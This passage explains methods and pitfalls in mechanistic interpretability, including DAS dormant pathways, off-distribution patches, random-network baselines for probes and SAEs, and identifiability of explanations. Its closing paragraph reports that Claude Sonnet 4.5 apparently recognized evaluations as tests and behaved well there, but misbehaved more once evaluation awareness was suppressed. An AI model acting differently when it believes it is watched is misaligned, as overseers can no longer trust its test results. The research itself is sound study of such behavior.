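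Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction inside that MLP and, for comparison, another in the residual stream after the same layer. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much this reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average after patching.

They also split each learned direction into a part that later computation can read and a part it can't. The MLP turns 3,072 internal values into an update of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions inside it have no effect on the update. Every direction in the residual stream reaches some later component, so there they kept the part that the three main name-copying heads read.

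| What the researchers patched | Drop in the right name's lead | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the component that the rest of the model does not use was removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the correct name's lead. The residual-stream direction kept its effect in both comparisons.

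They expect such directions to be common because each only has to combine two other directions inside the MLP. The first varies with the signal, and some direction will do so whenever the signal is in the residual stream, which the MLP takes as input. The second can reproduce the signal, which is possible because the MLP can write to nearly any direction in the residual stream. Intervening on the combination would then work in any MLP between a component that sends a signal and one that receives it, whatever the MLP itself does. In GPT-2, they found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They therefore also doubt that the MLP contains two real contributions that cancel, since training can't have put such contributions into random weights.

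ROME changes a fact that a model recalls, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, by adjusting the weights of one MLP. Dormant pathways may also explain why it works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL was nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, and that the intervention stopped working once they removed the direction's unreadable part. An edit that uses a dormant pathway is enough for someone who only wants to change the fact, but its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

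Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They point out that the working unit of the three-unit network fails the readable-part test, since its readable part produces only 20% of its effect. The same calculation gives 40% for the mixed direction, so the test makes the working unit look like the worse explanation. Rescaling both readable parts to their original length makes each produce the full effect, because a network with one output has only one readable direction. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the working unit in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs and different directions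 can have different readable parts.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from language models is weak. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of its answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In a separate experiment on recalled facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could succeed by always producing the answer it was trained on. Makelov and colleagues defend the small number of flips by noting that several components usually share a signal, and three shifts of 46.7% would reverse the answer.

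The two groups agree about what GPT-2 does, since Wu and colleagues also find almost no information about name order in its MLPs. They disagree about whether the DAS result would have misled a careful researcher. A researcher who looked for flipped answers would have dismissed it, but one who looked at the right name's lead might have credited the MLP with nearly half of the effect. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

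### Activations that ordinary inputs never produce

The silent unit's value of 2 illustrates a more general problem. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods: shifting activations by the difference between two averages, replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

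This can happen even when the model can produce each number in the patched activation individually. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers and always lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. If a researcher combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0), so no input can produce it.

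Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. They illustrate the second case with a small network that assigns an input to class A if its three units add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. The third unit computes

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is 0 for every natural activation of either class. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

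| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the shift: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shift changes the answer to A for both B activations. In the last row it does so through unit 1, which the network also uses for natural members of A. In the row above, it works only because unit 3 becomes active, which never happens naturally. A researcher who checks only the answers will miss this difference and count both as successes. An unnatural activation can also leave the answer unchanged in the tested contexts but change it in others, which is a risk for anyone who plans to leave a steering direction switched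 on.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. Both successes support the weaker claim that the shift can turn B into A, but the success through unit 3 is no evidence that the network normally distinguishes the classes along this direction.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a term to the training of DAS that pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. The term reduces both harmless and pernicious departures from natural activations, and the researchers had no general method for telling which kind remained.

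### Pathways planted on purpose

Testing such a method requires cases where the researcher knows which successes depend on a hidden pathway. To create these cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

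Each planted unit measures how far an activation x in a later layer lies along a direction u, and is active only above a threshold b:

unit = max(0, u·x − b)

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any test prompt. If that value is 3 and b is 3.5, the unit is 0 on every test prompt, so the model behaves as before. An intervention that pushes u·x to 5 gives the unit a value of 1.5, which can change the answer. To find out whether a success depended on the planted pathways, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back.

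In Liu and Chen's tests, a patched activation's distance from natural ones did not reliably identify the successes that used a planted pathway. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest. On the pronoun task, both measures did worse than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 depending on the model and the type of pathway. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Successes through planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than genuine ones, plausibly because a small change can be enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Two other distance measures did better in some models and worse than guessing in others.

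Their alternative looks at what happens after the patch. For each neuron in the later MLPs, they recorded the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, and calculated

hidden contribution = lead lost through clamping / typical lead on ordinary prompts

Suppose a patch gives "she" a lead of 4 over "he", and clamping activity to its natural ranges reduces the lead to 1. Activity outside those ranges therefore supplied 3 of the 4. An ordinary prompt typically produces a lead of 2.5, so the hidden contribution is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, which means the out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical lead.

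Ranking successes by this number identified those that used planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. The test is designed to detect something close to this, so Liu and Chen treat these scores as an upper bound. For a harder test, they spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range, so that only the combination was unusual. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations toward nearby natural combinations before clamping raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen. On the pronoun task it stayed near chance in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57), so detecting these pathways remains an unsolved problem.

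When DAS was trained in a model with the easily detected kinds of planted pathway, its reliance on them differed between tasks. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes got most of their lead from those pathways. On the verb task, where GPT-2's own signal is strong, the share was at most 7%. Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. On the pronoun task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of prompts, mostly through the planted pathways. They also tried penalizing unnatural activity in later layers, though only in GPT-2. For unrestricted DAS on the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that came mostly from planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. When DAS could not use the genuine directions, nearly all of the successes that remained under the penalty still came from planted pathways.

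To measure how often hidden pathways matter in unmodified models, Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on them and counted successes with a hidden contribution above 1. For standard interventions, including DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and none in Qwen. Even restricted DAS produced no such cases among 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B when they excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the one that ordinary DAS had found. In Qwen, however, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on the verb task exceeded the threshold (49 of 154 in one version and 47 of 155 in another). Liu and Chen call these candidates because clamping can disturb later layers and exaggerate how much the answer depended on unusual activity.

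The low figures for standard interventions are reassuring only about pathways that are easy to detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on such pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last position in the text, so it can miss a pathway that acts through attention.

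### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching a single direction can have a larger effect than patching the entire activation without isolating a concept more cleanly, although researchers often take the larger effect as a sign that it does. In GPT-2's residual stream, patching a single learned direction reduced the correct name's lead by 140.7%, while patching the entire activation reduced it by 123.6%.

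Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations at a site, and let g record how strongly the output responds to each number there. If the output responds in a straight line, patching the whole activation changes it by g·Δ. A patch along a direction d of length 1 copies only the part of Δ that lies along d, so

effect of patching along d = (g·d) × (d·Δ)

If we split the activation into orthogonal directions, these effects add up to g·Δ. So if one direction has an effect of 3 and the total is 2, the other directions together lower the output by 1.

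For example, suppose two prompts produce activations that differ by Δ = (2, 0), and the output rises by 1 per unit of the first component and 1.73 per unit of the second. The direction d = (0.87, 0.5) gives these results.

| What the researcher patches | Change in the activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | 2 |
| The part along d | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |
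| The rest | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 |

The second number is the same across the prompts, but patching along d changes it by 0.87, and that change produces half of the effect. The rest of the activation "pulls back" only in the sense that including it in the patch would return the second number to its natural value.

The usual training objective for DAS favors directions like this one. It rewards a higher probability for the intended answer, and it keeps rewarding a larger effect after the patch has matched what the whole activation does. Training can increase the effect by turning d away from Δ and toward g, until d lies halfway between them. If θ is the angle between Δ and g, and all pairs of prompts share roughly the same two directions, then

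largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole activation = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

In the example, θ is 60° and the ratio is 1.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. They measured at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the whole input. The median effect of DAS there ranged across 14 models from 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of patching the whole activation.

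To confirm that the objective was responsible, they kept everything else the same, including the starting directions, and trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input rather than maximize the answer's probability. The resulting effect was typically within 3% of that target. They also ruled out that a second difference between the prompts had reduced the whole-state effect. In sentences with subject-verb agreement, changing only the subject's number gave about the same excess as changing both its number and the noun itself.

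DAS also had a larger effect than whole-state patching earlier in the network, at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no clear positive effect, even when Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the site together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median 4% as large as the effect of replacing the input. Much of DAS's extra effect came through changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, DAS lost 58% of its extra effect, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. The clamping test can't detect changes of this kind, so its low figures for DAS in unmodified models don't conflict with these results.

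### Using the whole state as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Whole-state patching learns nothing, so no training objective can inflate it. Their check has three steps:

1. Measure the whole-state effect, patching the site alone or together with one other part of the sentence at that layer, whichever gives the site the larger effect, and calculate its margin of error.
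2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole-state effect isn't clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the model uses the site.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention held fixed. The table shows some of their results for a small Qwen model that completes the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". An effect of 1 is as large as the effect of replacing the whole review with one of the opposite sentiment.

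| Site | DAS effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Share of DAS effect lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | About 0 | – | 88% |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The whole-state effects suggest that the model relies more on "sweet" at layer 8 than on "cherished" at layer 10, but a researcher who looked only at the DAS column would think the reverse.

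Rankings of methods have the same problem. On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by how far their interventions move the output, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's measurements in six models and found that this lead was excess effect and that DAS had not located better sites.

The check would have flagged the disputed MLP in GPT-2, where the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole MLP had an effect of −8%. But it compares only the sizes of effects, so a wrong direction can pass if its effect is the right size. In the three-unit network, the mixed direction passes because it changes the output by 4, exactly as much as patching all three units. Whole-state patching can also miss a real mechanism when two contributions at a site cancel, and the check alone can't show whether those contributions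 are real. A ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the direction is wrong, either. Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for their residual-stream direction, including that the heads known to produce the signal write to it.

The reference, whole-state patching, removes the influence of training from the measurement, but it doesn't isolate what one component does by itself. In one model, patching two words together had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole input, because the patched run mixed activations from two different sentences. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching a component generally includes interactions with the states of other components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and the patched activation.

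The check also covers only patches, which copy activations from a second run. An engineer who trains an edit to stop a model from refusing the nurse has no whole activation to compare the edit with. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a behavior may suppress it through a route the model doesn't normally use and leave the original route in place. Testing for this would require a similar reference for ablation and steering, which they leave to future work.

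## Different explanations that pass the same test

Even when an engineer has ruled out dormant pathways and inflated effects, so that every edit acts through the computation the model ordinarily uses, the results may still fit several explanations. A test identifies an explanation only if every rival explanation would fail it, a requirement that statisticians call identifiability. Faulty interventions mislead the engineer about what the model does, but even sound ones can give correct results every time without meeting this requirement.

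*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example that can be adapted to refusal. Components A and B both switch on when a prompt is harmful, and the model refuses if either is on. To test an explanation, the engineer ablates every component the explanation leaves out and checks whether the model still refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. The engineer then switches on one component at a time while the model processes a harmless prompt.

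| Explanation | Passes the ablation test | Prediction with A switched on | Prediction with B switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone causes refusals | Yes | Refuses | Answers |
| B alone causes refusals | Yes | Answers | Refuses |
| Either one causes refusals | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Neither causes refusals | No | Answers | Answers |

Three explanations pass the ablation test, and running it on more prompts would not separate them. Choosing the simplest one doesn't help either, because that would discard the correct explanation and leave the two wrong ones tied. Researchers do have a good reason to prefer small explanations, because any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Switching on each component singles out the third explanation, because the model refuses both times and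 only that explanation predicts it.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. Some places passed the test by chance because the scan measured many places and the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

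*The Dead Salmons* uses the name for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. In its simplest example, the system is a copy of BERT with random weights, and some of its activations correlate with whether a film review is positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons deals with those correlations. It doesn't deal with a probe that scores far above guessing on a random network, so the paper proposes using random networks as the baseline:

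p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, p can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on the random networks. A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so a probe can presumably learn which words favorable reviews contain. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

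The baseline can also help separate what a model's layers add from what its input already contains. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, a probe could partly predict a place's coordinates from the lists of numbers that represent the words in its name, before any layer had processed them (R² of about 0.45). Random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38. Trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the probe's predictions were clearly better with trained layers than with random ones.

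If a random network gets the same score as the trained model, the score is not evidence that the trained model learned to compute the property. The trained model's activations may still contain the property, and later layers may still use it. *The Dead Salmons* makes this point about parts of speech, since much of that information is available from the words themselves and is still present after random layers process them.

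### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Labels for SAE features can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomized versions of them. The first version replaced every weight with random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained weights. The second kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and randomized everything else. The third was the model before training. They also built a control that gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred, so no feature could consistently track a word.

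They labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels with the token-level fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

The labels for the random networks may well be accurate. Features in these networks tended to respond to one token or a few, so a label that names those tokens predicts well when the feature responds. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract. The label score doesn't measure that difference.

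Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. They first used artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200, so they could check whether an SAE had found the right ones. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as happens in language models, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Very different sets of directions can therefore reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the true set.

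The researchers then trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each. In one restricted version, they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they fixed the weights that detect the features. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

One of their tests was causal editing. The researchers trained a filter to choose which features to edit, then replaced those features' strengths in a sentence about Paris with their strengths from a run on Tokyo. A good edit changes the country from France to Japan but leaves the language as French. The score averages the success rates for changing the target and preserving the rest. The table's two columns come from different SAE designs.

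| SAE | Variance reproduced | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Detection weights fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAE also came close to the trained one in label accuracy (0.88 against 0.90). Even when the directions were fixed at random, the best single feature predicted concepts such as sentiment as accurately as the trained SAE's best feature (0.70 for both). An SAE has so many features that some will match a concept by chance.

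The soft-frozen SAE is only partly random, because a minimum cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37°, so training can supply up to 36% of its squared length. The two fully frozen SAEs are a stricter baseline, and their causal editing scores make them look better than they are. An edit that changed nothing would average 0.5, because it would always preserve the language and never change the country. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that, and the fully frozen ones only 0.07 to 0.13 above it. Causal editing therefore distinguishes trained features from fully random ones, but a researcher without a baseline could easily mistake a score of 0.6 for a sign of real features.

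Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A trained SAE may still have found real features even if it only matches a random baseline. If an SAE or probe does beat the baseline, that rules out only one rival explanation. For instance, a probe on the unread copy B could predict refusals far better than a probe on any random network, although B never causes a refusal.

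### Maps that do the network's work

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. The researcher then translates an activation, replaces one variable with its value from another input, translates the result back, and lets the network finish running. The score is the share of these replacements after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. In DAS, a common version of this test, the map is a rotation and each variable corresponds to one or more directions.

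Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test rules out nothing if the map can take any invertible form. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map gives a perfect score, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
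4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly for every input.

Under these assumptions, a map can work like a lookup table. Each activation corresponds to only one input, so the map can calculate what the algorithm would output after the patch and write an activation that produces that output.

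A circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows this on a small scale. The task is to look at two pairs of pictures and output 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise. The proposed algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The circuit does something else. Its unit 1 records whether the first pair matches, its unit 2 already holds the final answer, and the output copies unit 2. No unit records whether the second pair matches, but a map can calculate it:

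second pair matches = 1 if units 1 and 2 are equal, and 0 otherwise

The table starts from an input in which both pairs match.

| What the researcher does | First pair matches, by the map | Second pair matches, by the map | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sets "first pair matches" to 0 through the map | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets unit 1 to 0 directly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

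The patch through the map, like every other patch of this kind, gives the output that the algorithm predicts. But the map made the comparison when it translated back into units and wrote the new answer into unit 2. The circuit never compares the two results, and changing unit 1 alone has no effect on the output. A linear map couldn't calculate the new answer, because no weighted sum of the two units, even with a constant added, is always 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ.

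The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, but Sutter and colleagues found that training can often produce a good one. On a version of the same matching task, a flexible map scored over 80% on a network with random weights. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, flexible maps scored almost perfectly on Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models that were too small to learn the task. Since these networks can't do the task, the maps must have supplied much of the solution. But training didn't produce a good map for an algorithm that starts by copying the first item. Every kind of map scored near 50%, which the researchers attribute to the map having too little capacity.

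### What justifies a restriction on the map

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, a researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

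Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older debate about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that loose definitions make it trivial to claim that a system runs a program, because one can always find a suitable map. Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, since the researcher can use the map to control the output. But they deny that every such map gives a good explanation, because we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child solves the matching task for shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the child should also be able to solve it for arrows, but a map tailored to the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

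On this view, a restriction is justified if it leads to explanations that hold for new inputs, and the best restriction may differ between systems. One of Sutter's experiments supports the emphasis on new inputs. The flexible map scored poorly on the test sentences when they used different names from the training sentences.

Linear maps can still support false explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to an ordinary English model that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. No later part of the model reads this unit. A linear map can combine it with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching the combination from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" can then change "is" to "are", which makes it look as if the model uses plural verbs for women.

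The combination resembles the mixed direction in the three-unit network, but here the model normally uses the direction that changes the verb. Avoiding dormant pathways is therefore not enough to prevent the error. The researchers report that DAS found such combinations in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the imagined case, an ordinary run refutes the explanation, because the model writes "is" after both sentences.

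### The range of interventions is part of the claim

Whether an explanation passes can also depend on which interventions the researcher chooses to run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore defines fidelity as an average over stated ranges of inputs and interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a handwritten-digit classifier by reducing one layer from 512 units to 256. In each trial, every remaining unit had a probability p of taking its value from a different image, with matching swaps in the original network. The table shows how often the two networks then predicted the same digit.

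| How Asiaee simplified the layer | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merged units using fitted formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Kept units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With p = 0.1, about 26 of the 256 units change, and the results support the claim that all three simplified networks match the original at least 90% of the time. With p = 0.5, about 128 units change, and the results don't support that claim for any of them. Both findings are correct because they concern swaps of different sizes. The last row is a random baseline, and it shows that small swaps hardly distinguish a careful simplification from a random one.

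Larger swaps separate the methods more clearly, but they also mix activations from two images more thoroughly, so some of the disagreement at p = 0.5 could come from combinations that no image would produce. The choice of agreement measure also matters more at p = 0.5. In a separate comparison, fidelity at that level was 67% when Asiaee compared only the predicted digits and 58% when the measure used the predicted probabilities. The choice made no detectable difference at p = 0.2 and below.

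Asiaee's method gives margins of error that remain valid even if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good enough. Asiaee notes that the method solves an estimation problem and doesn't establish whether an explanation captures the causal structure. More trials make a score more precise but can't rule out a rival explanation that predicts the same score.

### Finding a test that the rivals would fail

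Suppose the engineer patches activations along one direction from refused prompts into harmless ones, and the model then refuses the harmless prompts. The engineer believes the direction represents danger, but it could represent alarming words instead. By stating this alternative, the engineer can see which patches are worth running.

| Prompt that supplies the patch | Prediction if the direction represents danger | Prediction if it represents alarming words |
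|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, alarming words | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless request, alarming words | Answers | Refuses |
| Dangerous request, mild words | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless request, mild words | Answers | Answers |

Only the middle two rows can distinguish the explanations. A thousand more successful patches from prompts like those in the first row would make the result look stronger but would not favor either explanation. The swap proposed for Claude's addition can also distinguish between the two methods, because they predict different sums.

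If the engineer learned the direction by training on patches, the deciding patches should not come from the training set. The flexible maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* worked on new sentences with familiar names but not on sentences with new names, so setting aside a random sample isn't enough. The held-out cases should differ from the training cases in something the explanation treats as irrelevant. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers. If the model does this by comparing numbers, an explanation fitted to prices in one currency should also hold for Canadian dollars and Turkish lira.

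When the engineer can't find a test that separates the remaining explanations, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them. An engineer who had run only the ablation test on components A and B would report that A alone, B alone or either one could be causing the refusals. Anyone who then removed A to stop the refusals would know that B might still cause them.

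## Whether an explanation that only predicts is enough

An engineer who can't tell whether A, B or either one causes a model's refusals can still predict them, because all three explanations forecast the same answers to ordinary prompts. If prediction is the purpose of an explanation, the engineer has no reason to keep looking. The argument for stopping there has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People want explanations of a model so that they can foresee its behavior.
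2. A correlate can foresee that behavior as well as a cause can.
3. An explanation that predicts accurately therefore doesn't need causal validity as well.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this argument. They call their aim instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are for predicting observations, whether or not the things they mention are real. They also point out that geneticists learn a lot from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers.

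To test the idea, the researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A model could learn to count, accepting any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, or it could learn to check that the brackets nest properly. The two rules agree on every training string but disagree on the strings the researchers held back.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in training |
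|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| `(()(` | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | No |

All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but their answers to the new ones varied widely. Li and colleagues tried to predict those answers using only attention patterns on familiar strings. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all others. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, only 68% of those that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

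On models left out of the analysis, the presence of a head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85. The training settings (depth, width and strength of regularization) predicted it better, with an AUROC of 0.95, so someone who knew them had little need to examine the model's internals. But when the test models used a combination of settings that none of the other models had, the AUROC for the settings fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the AUROC for the heads was still 0.73.

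A researcher who relied on ablation would probably have dismissed these heads. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effect on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new ones.

The researchers also report that, for one type of head, evening out the attention made models reject more of the new strings, so the heads seemed to suppress the rule they predicted. But this result depends on sorting the heads by their attention on the new strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have. When the researchers sorted them by attention on familiar strings, as in the forecast, evening out the attention tended to make models with either type of head follow the nesting rule less. The heads behind the 96% figure may therefore include real causes.

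Their second experiment is a cleaner example of a predictor that isn't a cause. They studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Some models had a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb, here "does". Based on the reported precision and recall, about 45 of the 59 models with this head used the grammatical rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. Ablating the heads changed the models' behavior by less than a percentage point, although other parts of the models could have compensated.

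Both experiments needed a population of models. Li and colleagues guessed the link from what the heads attend to, but confirmed it only by comparing many models, which a developer with one large model can't do.

### What the pragmatic program gives up

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a related position after years of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal and can be measured on today's models.

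Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers understood little else about what was happening in the model. Google DeepMind concludes that "partial understanding sufficed".

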